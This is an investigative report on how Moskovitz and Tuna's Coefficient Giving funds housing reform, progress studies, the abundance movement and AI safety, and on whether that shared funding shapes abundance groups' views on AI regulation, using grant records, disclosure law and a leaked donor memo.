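# Donors who fund housing abundance, progress policy and AI safety

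## The causes, the donors and the question

Since the mid-2010s, a handful of people with technology fortunes have funded campaigns to build more housing in American cities, think tanks that want science and construction to move faster, and organizations that study how advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm. The most prominent are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Funding both housing and AI safety is an unusual combination, because housing campaigners mostly try to remove rules, while many people who worry about AI want new ones. Some commentators think the shared money explains why parts of the pro-building world are receptive to worries about AI, though how receptive they are is also an open question.

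### Four movements

YIMBY stands for "yes in my backyard," a reply to homeowners who say "not in my backyard." YIMBY groups want cities and states to allow more homes, chiefly by loosening zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build on a plot. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls that in the early and mid-2010s many academics already thought zoning pushed up rents, but almost nobody was organizing around the idea. Open New York, a typical YIMBY group, helped to pass City of Yes, a 2024 reform that cut parking requirements and made it easier to add a small second home to a plot or turn offices into apartments. The city's planners expect the reform to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, Berger and Reid report in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (2025), but the shortage runs to hundreds of thousands.

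Progress studies began in 2019, when Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling for a new discipline to work out what drives scientific, technological and economic progress. Its supporters write, hold conferences and start small institutes more than they lobby. A typical organization is Roots of Progress, a nonprofit that has held a yearly conference since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opened in 2021, has closer ties to government. In 2023 its staff worked with the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much of American basic research, to test new ways of funding risky projects.

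The abundance movement extends the YIMBY argument from housing to energy, infrastructure, health care and science. Its members believe that permits, reviews and slow agencies keep these things scarce and expensive, and that governments could fix much of this by removing such obstacles. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022, and in 2025 he and Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, published the book *Abundance*. Berger and Reid distinguish the movement from progress studies by its "explicit policy focus."

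The abundance movement is so loosely defined that it is hard to pick a typical organization. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile article in The New Republic, describes Inclusive Abundance as the movement's main organizing arm. Inclusive Abundance's list of abundance organizations includes the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the libertarian Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity, the political operation of the industrialist Charles Koch. The movement's views on AI therefore depend on how much of that list is counted.

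AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and to detect when they don't. Policy people work on testing, disclosure and legal duties for AI companies. A few writers and programmers worried about such harm long before 2015, but few donors did, and Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field that year. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains newcomers, started as a side project of some students around Stanford, and its first official cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and its staff report that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

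### How Coefficient Giving works

Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna explains in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz found no organization ready to advise people with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. Instead of hiring staff, they set up a project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The project, GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and split from GiveWell in 2017 as a limited liability company (LLC). Such an LLC gives up a charity's tax advantages, but its staff can work on things that would be awkward for a private foundation, such as investing in companies or giving to advocacy groups. Open Philanthropy cited housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington as an example of why this freedom was worth the lost tax advantages.

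A grant usually starts when a staff investigator finds a promising person or organization. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator writes up the idea for senior colleagues, then spends one to three months on research, which takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Senior staff then decide whether to back the grant. If they do, Coefficient Giving generally recommends it to a separate legal entity that holds the money and runs its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants approved by senior staff have been funded, so in practice Coefficient Giving makes the decision. After payment, the investigator checks in, often every six months, and reviews the grantee again before any renewal. If the funder influences what its grantees think, renewal is a likely time for it, though most grantees don't have to submit formal written reports.

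According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, both donors sit on the LLC's four-person board, which Tuna chairs, along with Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell. Tuna says the people who know a subject best set the direction, and that she was slow to feel the urgency of AI safety. But the couple decide which causes are open to funding. *An update from Good Ventures* reported their decision to leave a handful of smaller causes, worth less than 5% of annual grantmaking, and by default to enter no new ones in the near term.

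Different people handle the housing money and the AI money. Matt Clancy's team runs the Abundance and Growth Fund, which took over the older grantmaking on land use and innovation policy. The fund is part of the organization's global health and wellbeing side, under Otis Reid. The AI teams are part of the global catastrophic risks side, under the president, Emily Oehlsen. Berger oversees both sides. He made the first YIMBY grants as program officer for US policy and was at first skeptical of the AI work.

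Each of these programs has been a fund open to other donors since November 2025. The Abundance and Growth Fund was already open to them when it launched in March 2025, with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Good Ventures put in $60 million, and other private donors matched it. Collison also contributed, but Berger and Reid's announcement does not give the amount. The New Republic credits him with the whole matching sum, which looks like a misreading of the announcement.

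The fund's $120 million is a modest sum for Coefficient Giving, which directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the organization has committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, more than 35 times the abundance fund's starting budget for a period of the same length. But $120 million goes much further in housing and innovation advocacy, which are small fields. Berger and Reid estimate that it nearly tripled what the organization had previously committed to them.

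The mix of donors may change soon. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of executives at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But if much of that money goes to Coefficient Giving, some of the donors behind both causes will have a direct financial stake in how governments regulate AI.

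### A short timeline

- 2015: Open Philanthropy makes its first grants for housing reform and, in the same year, for AI safety.
- 2019: Collison and Cowen publish the essay that gives progress studies its name.
- 2021: The Institute for Progress opens, with Open Philanthropy among its founding donors.
- 2022: Thompson coins the phrase "abundance agenda."
- October 2024: Supporters of the abundance movement hold a conference in Washington.
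- March 2025: Open Philanthropy announces the Abundance and Growth Fund on the 11th, and *Abundance* reaches bookshops a week later.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

By 2015, Moskovitz and Tuna were funding housing and AI safety, four years before progress studies had a name and seven years before "abundance" was a slogan. There were hardly any AI rules to fight over then, which makes it less likely that they took up housing to win allies for AI rules. That could still have been a motive for later grants, including those from the 2025 fund.

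### Who has to name their donors

This money is hard to follow through public records because American law sets different requirements for different kinds of organization. Under the tax code, a 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts. It may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. Private foundations such as Good Ventures are also 501(c)(3)s, with stricter limits. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization, which in politics usually means an advocacy group. It may lobby without limit and do some campaigning, but its donors get no deduction. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, takes the deduction at once, and later suggests where the money should go.

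| Vehicle | Does the public learn who gave to it? | Does it have to list the grants it makes? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, such as the Good Ventures Foundation | Yes, for larger donors | Yes |
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) such as Coefficient Giving Advisors | No. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gets the names of larger donors, and the public copy leaves them out | Yes, above $5,000 to American organizations |
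| Donor-advised fund, at a charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | No | The charity lists its grants without saying whose account paid |
| Advocacy group, a 501(c)(4) such as the Coefficient Giving Action Fund | No. A 2020 Treasury rule ended even the duty to name donors to the IRS | Yes, above $5,000 to American organizations |
| LLC, such as Coefficient Giving LLC | No public tax return of this kind | No |
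| Candidate's campaign or super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend without limit but not give to candidates) | Yes, above $200 in federal races | It reports its spending to the Federal Election Commission |

Advocacy groups that pay for election advertising also have to report the spending, and sometimes a few of the donors behind it. Some states require more disclosure than federal law does.

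Suppose Coefficient Giving's staff recommend $500,000 for a housing charity and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation pays it. The community foundation's tax return will include the housing charity in a very long list of recipients. The charity's return will show a $500,000 gift but not the giver's name. Neither form need mention Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Moskovitz or Tuna. Grantees find this confusing enough that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains why the money comes from an organization with a different name.

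Outsiders can trace which donors fund which causes mostly because the funder chooses to let them. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes deciding grant by grant whether to publish anything, and sometimes delaying publication when the grantee asks. Disclosure has become less complete since Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. Each fund now shows its own featured grants instead of listing them in a single central database, and names only the donors who agree to it, as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains. Donors also have many ways to give anonymously. Slides on charitable giving from UTCLE, the continuing-education program of the University of Texas law school, treat anonymity as one of several factors a donor weighs when choosing a giving vehicle. A published grant is therefore good evidence that money changed hands,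 but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

### The puzzle

Some people in the abundance movement say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some abundance groups back binding rules for the companies that build it. Others lobby against such rules, and many say nothing. Safety tests before a release, incident reports and licenses resemble the permits and paperwork that the movement blames for the housing shortage. Coefficient Giving both criticizes housing rules and supports AI safeguards. When it announced its new name, it said that strict zoning slows growth and, two sentences later, called for technical and policy safeguards on AI.

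The New Republic argues nearly the opposite about the same donors, saying that Silicon Valley money has made the movement too fond of AI. Its evidence is mostly about who the movement associates with. The Abundance 2025 conference had about as much programming on AI as on housing. Its featured speakers included Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, and a policy director from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One sponsor was Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include AI companies. The article treats Moskovitz's fortune as another source of technology money, though it also funds a large part of AI safety. If one donor's giving can explain both why abundance groups are infatuated with AI and why they are afraid of it, knowing who the donor is does little to predict a group's views, and we have to look at which groups took which money and what they said afterwards.

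Some of the disagreement is about words. A person can want more data centers and also want the law to make AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. "Favorable treatment of AI risk" therefore means only saying that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, or backing binding duties on its developers. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't count, and neither does annoyance at data centers, the subject of much of The New Republic's article. Silence on AI risk counts as neither favorable nor unfavorable. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled telling someone who asked for the abundance line on AI, "We want nothing to do with that."

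Even a close match between funding and opinion would not show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a funder may simply pick groups that already agree with it. Coefficient Giving's staff choose most of their grantees themselves, after long conversations, so the two would be likely to agree even if the money had no influence. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by comparing groups that took the money with similar groups that did not, and by comparing what a group said about AI before its first grant with what it said later.

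## Grant records of Coefficient Giving

To compare groups that took the shared money with groups that didn't, we need to know who took it. Until November 2025, Open Philanthropy kept a public database that provided much of this information. An entry usually had the recipient, the amount, the month, a sentence or two on the purpose, and a "focus area," meaning the program that paid. The focus area is especially useful when, for example, a pro-building think tank starts publishing on AI risk. If the AI program paid for the think tank's work, that is some evidence that the funder was paying for AI safety advocacy. If the innovation program paid, the funder may have had nothing to do with the think tank's interest in AI.

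### Housing

Berger's first housing grants were small, but they made Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of the young YIMBY movement. In Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, he recalls backing the first YIMBYtown conference; California YIMBY, which campaigns for changes in state law; and CaRLA, a legal group that sued cities for blocking homes.

California YIMBY got $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in April 2018, according to *California YIMBY — General Support (April 2018)* on Longterm Wiki, an independent site that keeps a copy of the funder's grant records. A year later it got $2 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)*. Open Philanthropy had already backed groups in expensive places such as Seattle and Washington, D.C., and now wanted to change policy across California. Open Philanthropy also gave the group $350,000 to complete a match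 it had promised earlier, and California YIMBY planned to spend this money on staff for organizing, communications and data. Open Philanthropy noted that a 501(c)(4) advocacy group had made this last grant.

Elsewhere the usual grant was two years of general support, often followed by another. Abundant Housing Massachusetts got $600,000 in March 2023, two years after its previous grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Abundant Housing Massachusetts — General Support (2023)*. CalHDF, formerly CaRLA, got $440,000 in November 2023 to continue its lawsuits, and its previous grant was in December 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *CalHDF — General Support (2023)*. Futurewise got $450,000 in April 2023 for housing advocacy in Washington State. By around mid-2025 the grants extended to Australia, where Open Philanthropy's database lists $500,000 for YIMBY Melbourne.

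Berger and Reid put the total for housing at almost $27 million between 2015 and March 2025, or a little under $3 million a year. The grants' stated purposes are about housing, and most of the groups had no obvious reason to take a position on AI. A group that needs a renewal every two years has a reason not to annoy its funder, whatever the grant was for, but keeping quiet about AI would be enough to avoid that.

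### Innovation policy and progress studies

Open Philanthropy began funding innovation policy in 2021 and had given over $20 million by March 2025, roughly half of it to the Institute for Progress. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* lists $2,215,000 in October 2021 for a year and a half of research and advocacy on subjects including immigration and science funding. Three general support grants, also filed under innovation policy, followed in 2023 and were worth $9,341,660 over three years. The four grants total about $11.6 million, several times what California YIMBY got from the three grants above.

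The institute had other rich backers from the start. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the since-convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; the brothers Patrick and John Collison; and Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen's grant program. It also gives the institute's mission as speeding up progress "while safeguarding humanity's future," a kind of phrase common among people who worry about catastrophes. If the founders already had that worry, Open Philanthropy may have chosen to fund them partly because of it, and the funding would not be needed to explain the institute's later interest in AI risk.

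The other innovation grants are mostly academic. They include $1,005,774 to the University of Ottawa for the Institute for Replication, which reruns published studies to see whether the results hold up, and $1.1 million to the University of Pennsylvania for work on high-skilled immigration. Grants like these seem unlikely to affect what the abundance movement thinks about AI.

Roots of Progress received much less than the Institute for Progress. Good Ventures lists a $100,000 grant for the 2025 Roots of Progress conference, and Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute — Annual Conference* dates the grant to April 2025. The money came from the Abundance and Growth Fund. The planned topics were AI, policy, longevity and manufacturing, so the fund helped pay for a conference partly about AI, though the AI sessions could have been about its uses or its dangers. Open Philanthropy had also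 supported the group in its early days.

### Who paid into the Abundance and Growth Fund

By the launch, other private funders had promised over $60 million to match Good Ventures' $60 million. Berger and Reid thank the matching donors in the plural and then mention Collison's contribution separately, so The New Republic can't be right that he gave the whole match. He either gave part of the match or gave in addition to it. Nobody has published the amount, so it could still be large.

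Around half of the fund's starting money came from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger and Reid name only Collison among these donors, who may not care about AI safety at all. This matters for the shared-money theory, which is about a funder with two causes, because the fund is partly a way for donors with only one of them to join in.

Coefficient Giving lists the fund's priorities as housing, innovation policy, energy, the abundance and progress movements, and newer interests such as clinical trials and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions). AI is not among them. Besides the grant to YIMBY Melbourne, the fund's early awards included $900,000 to the Center for Scientific Integrity for a project on medical evidence and $50,000 to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, toward the Abundance Conference.

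### How the AI money compares

The AI program is far larger and has grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving seems not to have expected this growth, since Berger wrote in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

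A few very large grants account for much of the increase. The largest is up to $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and experimental research on making AI systems do what people intend. Pirate Wires (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July, about a month after the nonprofit opened. Resolution says that $108 million is firm and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The full amount would exceed the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on all technical AI safety research in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

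Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are working against their users, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Together, the three organizations are to get nearly $300 million. Each of the three recommendations is larger than the total Open Philanthropy gave to housing and innovation policy before it set up the Abundance and Growth Fund.

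| Cause and period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, 2015 to March 2025 | Almost $27 million | Under $3 million |
| Innovation policy, 2021 to March 2025 | Over $20 million | About $5 million |
| Abundance and Growth Fund, three years from March 2025 | At least $120 million | At least $40 million |
| AI safety, 2024 | $168 million | $168 million |
| AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million |
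| AI safety, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |

Before the fund, housing and innovation policy together got about $8 million in an average year, so AI safety got over 20 times as much in 2024. The fund cut the ratio to about 9 to 1 in 2025, and this year's AI grants have raised it to about 25 to 1. These numbers are rough because the fund won't necessarily spend the same amount every year, and some of the AI commitments, like Redwood's, cover several years of work. The $1 billion would be smaller if we counted money in the year grantees spend it.

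Most of that money pays for researchers, computers and training, so it could never reach an abundance group. The AI program's policy grants resemble the abundance money, and they are of ordinary size. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants from around mid-2025 includes about $3 million for GovAI, a research center on AI policy, $2.3 million for Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks, and $1.6 million for SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit. A think tank that could write about either construction or AI would still notice which budget is growing faster. This could pull some groups toward AI work without anybody at Coefficient Giving asking them to.

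Coefficient Giving also makes AI grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, and Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. It says it encourages its strongest AI grantees to ask for more. This gives it real influence over what grantees do, though so far the examples are all groups that already worked on AI.

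### Who got money from both sides

AI program grants to pro-building groups would be the simplest evidence that Coefficient Giving wanted to turn those groups into allies on AI, but there are few such grants. The table lists the overlaps on record, along with three think tanks that people might expect to find among them.

| Recipient | From the housing, innovation or abundance programs | From the AI program |
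|---|---|---|
| Speculative Technologies | $250,000 for its Brains training program | $500,000 for a leadership training program |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $649,176 for research on science and innovation | $3.6 million for research on AI trends and impacts |
| Abundance Conference, through two nonprofits | $50,000 to the Breakthrough Institute | $10,000 to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative |
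| Institute for Progress | About $11.6 million, 2021 and 2023 | None known |
| Foundation for American Innovation | None known | $976,000, 2023 and 2024 |
| Niskanen Center | None known, but $960,000 from the immigration program, 2015 to 2020 | None known |

The list may well be incomplete, since Longterm Wiki counts 2,625 grants by the funder. Big universities are especially likely to receive grants from several programs, so MIT's funding from two of them means very little. The innovation money went to J-PAL, a center that runs randomized trials of social programs, for what Open Philanthropy called a new Science for Progress initiative. The AI money supported a different project, and a university doesn't have a position on AI law the way a think tank does.

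Speculative Technologies is the clearest case of an organization funded by two Coefficient Giving programs. The nonprofit's Brains program teaches people to run ambitious research programs that need many labs to work together. The innovation program paid for Brains, and the AI program later paid for what sounds like the same or closely related training. The AI team probably wanted more people who could run large AI safety projects. Speculative Technologies trains research managers and does little lobbying, so its grants are weak evidence for any plan to change the abundance movement's politics.

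#### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress has worked on AI policy for some time, but public records suggest that its Open Philanthropy money came from the innovation program. No grant to it from the AI program has turned up. The program label shows only which team made the decision, and the 2023 money was general support, so the institute could spend it on AI. Good Ventures' listing for the 2023 support described the institute's subjects as including high-skill immigration, metascience (the study of how to fund and organize research) and biosecurity, without mentioning AI.

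This case is complicated because people from the institute now run part of the funder. Caleb Watney, the institute's co-founder and co-chief executive, joined Coefficient Giving in July 2026. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) lists US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund and government relations as his responsibilities. At the institute he managed the work on AI, metascience and immigration. Matt Clancy, who runs the fund under him, also once worked at the institute.

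At least in US policy, the abundance and AI budgets now have the same manager instead of separate ones. A housing or science group that applies to the fund today knows that its grantmaker's manager also decides on AI policy. A test of whether abundance money affects views on AI should probably treat the years before July 2026 separately, because grantees then had less reason to think the two were connected.

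Grantees can also influence their donors, though people usually assume the reverse. Watney ran the institute's AI work before he went on to run Coefficient Giving's AI policy grants, and if the two organizations agree about AI in 2027, that will be one reason. We can't tell from their published positions which one influenced the other.

#### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank that also works on speeding up infrastructure permits. It is the best example of a group near the abundance movement that received AI safety funding for AI safety advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 from its AI program for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety." Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* dates that support to June 2023 and lists another $423,500 for the same purpose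 in July 2024.

The funder called the 2024 money an exit grant, meaning a final payment to help a group adjust when support ends. The record includes no reason for ending the support. The funding was public and had lasted little more than a year before the exit. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy simply wanting more AI safety work on the right and funding it. It fits less well with the idea that housing money creates sympathy for AI safety, because there is no known housing, innovation or abundance grant to the foundation.

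#### The Niskanen Center

The Niskanen Center is a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy described as libertarian and that now has a department named Abundance. Open Philanthropy gave it three grants, all for immigration policy. The first was $360,000 in October 2015, according to Longterm Wiki's *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy*. Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2018)* and *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)* list the other two grants, $400,000 in January 2018 and $200,000 in January 2020. Berger investigated both.

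Unlike most think tanks, the Niskanen Center publishes a list of everyone who gave it $10,000 or more, updated monthly. Neither the August 2025 list (Niskanen Center, 2025) nor the July 2026 list (Niskanen Center, 2026) names Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The lists have no department for AI, so they don't show any donor paying specifically for AI work, though the center could still use its general operating money for it.

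Niskanen's 2026 list does not identify every donor. Several are anonymous, including one who gave $1.5 million for general operations. Other gifts came from Fidelity Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which host donor-advised funds. In the 2025 list, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife, Laura, gave $3 million for criminal justice work from January 2024 to December 2026. In the 2026 list, Fidelity Charitable gave $3 million for criminal justice over the same dates. This is almost certainly the same money, so the names of other donors could be hidden in the same way.

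Niskanen has probably received no large direct support from Coefficient Giving since the 2020 grant. The center is a useful comparison because it has an abundance program but hardly any of the shared funding. However, Coefficient Giving's head of housing policy, Alex Armlovich, came from Niskanen, where he was a housing policy analyst.

### The $10,000 conference grant

The grant in the records that best fits the idea of deliberate alliance-building was for only $10,000. Open Philanthropy recommended it to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative for the Abundance Conference, with the stated purpose of bringing people together to find ways out of shortages of homes, energy and infrastructure. AI appears only in the second sentence of the description, which places the grant in the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

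The description doesn't give the year of the conference, but it dates from before November 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name. The October 2024 conference in Washington seems likelier than the 2025 one, because by around mid-2025 the Abundance and Growth Fund existed and was supporting the conference through the $50,000 grant to the Breakthrough Institute. In 2024 Open Philanthropy had no abundance program to send the organizers to, although its housing and innovation programs could presumably have paid.

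Open Philanthropy never published its reason for using AI money. The AI staff may have wanted policy people who care about building things to hear about AI risk or get to know the AI safety people in Washington. Perhaps someone on the AI team knew the organizers and had a small budget available. The staff may also have expected governments to have to deal with advanced AI, and so seen a conference on how government can work better as useful.

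The $10,000 grant was very small. If it was made in 2024, it was about one dollar in every 17,000 that the AI program committed that year. The fund gave five times as much for the same conference. Ten thousand dollars can help pay for an event, but a nonprofit can't hire anyone or start a program with it.

Berger's first YIMBY grants were also small and helped start a movement, but they went to the core budgets of young groups with few other funders, and Open Philanthropy kept renewing and increasing them. Nothing similar seems to have followed the conference grant on the AI side. It is fair to conclude that somebody in the AI program knew about the abundance movement and thought its conference was worth a little money. We would need more grants of the same kind, or the reasoning of the person who approved this one, to conclude that there was a strategy.

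### What the records miss

Some of the money that matters most for AI law may be the hardest to trace because it can go through the funder's political arm, which Longterm Wiki lists under its old name, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The political arm's tax returns come out long after the money is spent and don't include the database's focus area labels. The $350,000 given to California YIMBY is in the database only because Open Philanthropy chose to publish it.

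Coefficient Giving's grant database won't include its investments, such as its backing of *The Argument*, a magazine sympathetic to abundance ideas. It also won't include grants that Coefficient Giving never published. Some grantees pass money on to others. Resolution, for example, has a small budget to fund other people's alignment research, and the recipients may never appear in Coefficient Giving's records.

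Amounts can change after publication. Good Ventures lists $7.8 million for the Institute for Progress in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's page lists $9.3 million and refers to three grants. The lower figure seems to be an earlier version, so the funder probably added about $1.5 million later. For the institute's 2021 grant, Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* gives the amount as $2,115,000, but the description below it gives Open Philanthropy's recommendation as $2,215,000. Another donor may have paid the remaining $100,000, or somebody may have forgotten to update one of the figures after the grant changed in September 2022.

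The program labels have also changed, which makes it harder to use them to work out which program paid for a grant. Innovation policy and housing now belong to the Abundance and Growth Fund. Luke Muehlhauser's team, which used to make US AI policy grants, has become "AI Governance & International Policy," and Watney's new team is taking over the US part. Several older housing entries are labeled "housing policy reform," but their descriptions still use the earlier name, "land use reform." The funder changed the labels and left the descriptions alone, so the descriptions are the better guide to which program made those grants. The description of the $10,000 conference grant includes the AI program's name, so later relabeling probably doesn't explain why the grant is listed under that program.

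## Other tech donors: tax filings, published maps and leaked memos

Coefficient Giving's grant records cover only one group of the abundance movement's many donors. Some of the others run or oversee companies that build AI, which gives them a reason to dislike AI safety rules. If several of the other donors also funded AI safety, shared funding would more plausibly explain abundance groups' views. If hardly any did, a defender of that explanation would have to say why Moskovitz and Tuna's opinions should count for more than the other donors'.

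### The leaked memo

In 2025 Zack Rosen wrote a memo for rich people who were thinking of spending $10 million or more a year on California politics. Rosen founded the software company Pantheon and helped start California YIMBY. He also co-founded Abundance Network, which campaigns in cities for housing, transit and better-run government. The Phoenix Project, a San Francisco group that investigates political money, obtained the memo and gave it to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, which published it on June 12, 2026. Rosen confirmed that the memo was genuine. The article's author, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, works for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that has criticized the abundance movement for years.

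*Unlocking California* (Rosen, 2026) lists annual giving of $120 million by John Arnold, a former hedge fund manager in Texas, $40 million by Moskovitz, and $30 million, rising to $100 million, by Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft. The memo puts the total at about $200 million a year in one place and $250 million in another. The $260 million in the Prospect's article isn't in the memo. It is the sum of the three amounts with Ballmer at $100 million. With Ballmer at $30 million, the sum is $190 million.

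Rosen told the Prospect that the numbers were an estimate of committed money and that actual grants were "probably closer to $40M" in total. He said the memo was wrong about Arnold but didn't give the right amount, and he didn't answer a question about Ballmer and Moskovitz. A month later, *An Abundance of Influence* (Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an article in The Nation, reported the same correction as putting Arnold's giving alone at $40 million. The Prospect's version is probably more reliable because it came first and quotes Rosen. Still, $120 million spread over three years would also be $40 million a year, and Rosen may have listed a multi-year pledge as an annual one.

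The $40 million beside Moskovitz's name probably refers to the Abundance and Growth Fund, whose starting money works out to $40 million a year. About half of that came from other donors, so if Rosen meant the fund, Moskovitz and Tuna's own share was nearer $20 million a year. Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis probably counted the fund twice, because they add it to the money from the memo's three donors to reach a total of as much as $300 million a year.

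The Prospect also checked Rosen's estimate against two publicly announced funds: the Abundance and Growth Fund and the Recoding America Fund, which Jennifer Pahlka runs to improve how government works and which has $120 million for six years. It wrote that the two "would equal $64 million a year," but they average $40 million and $20 million, for a total of $60 million. That is still more than Rosen's $40 million for the whole movement. The funds may not have been spending at their average rate yet, or Rosen may have left out grants for things he doesn't think of as organizing.

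The memo's figures are unreliable, because Rosen was trying to impress a donor and has since withdrawn part of the list. If they are right, Moskovitz and Tuna would be supplying about a fifth of the money at Ballmer's lower figure and about 15% at his higher one, which would count against the idea that they set the movement's views.

Abundance Network has published its own version of the memo, Rosen's *Abundant California*. *Abundant California* leaves out the donors' names and the totals, and gives three examples of institutional support: the Abundance and Growth Fund, Arnold Ventures' Infrastructure Fund and the Recoding America Fund. The figures $260 million and about $40 million also appear there, but with a different meaning. California foundations spent $260 million on groups that oppose housing, and the YIMBY movement spent about $40 million against them.

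The leaked memo doesn't mention AI. Rosen was writing to Silicon Valley donors and wanted to start with housing, energy and transportation. He was willing to talk about technology policy, since he discussed Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political campaign, as a model some donors admired. If he had been promoting abundance groups as future allies on either side of the AI debate, the memo would have been a natural place to do it. He may have said other things to other donors.

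The Prospect published the memo with a second document, Abundance Network's *AN's Reading of American Political History* (2026), which argues that the rich should be involved. Rosen and his co-founder, Misha Chellam, argue that Democrats have more of a "product problem," meaning that they govern badly, than a marketing problem. They credit industrialists with making the reforms of the early 20th century possible and want today's business leaders to do the same. Gyauch-Lewis objects that this account leaves out the labor movement and most of the ordinary people who organized for those reforms.

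### Who pays for California YIMBY and Abundance Network

Rosen writes in his memo that Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz, Collison and Ken Duda, a co-founder of the networking company Arista, have provided more than 80% of California YIMBY's funding. He didn't withdraw this claim when the memo leaked, although the published version mentions only "tech founders."

Moskovitz and Tuna's share of that is hard to determine. At Rosen's figure of about $5 million a year, California YIMBY would have spent at most about $40 million since it began in 2017. The three Open Philanthropy grants described earlier total $2.85 million, or about 7% of that. Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis put the figure at nearly $15 million, or about 37%, but they include what they call the group's affiliates, among them YIMBY Law and YIMBY Action. Later grants may also explain some of the difference.

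Campaign filings support Rosen's claim that a few people matter a great deal. SomaliScan's *California YIMBY Victory Fund*, a copy of the filings of the group's campaign committee, lists $1.82 million from 301 contributors between 2018 and 2025. Stripe gave $500,000 of it in May 2019. Ken and Jen Duda gave $560,400 over six years, though two of their $100,000 gifts are dated two days apart and could be one gift entered twice. Even without the possible duplicate, Stripe and the Dudas provided more than half of the total.

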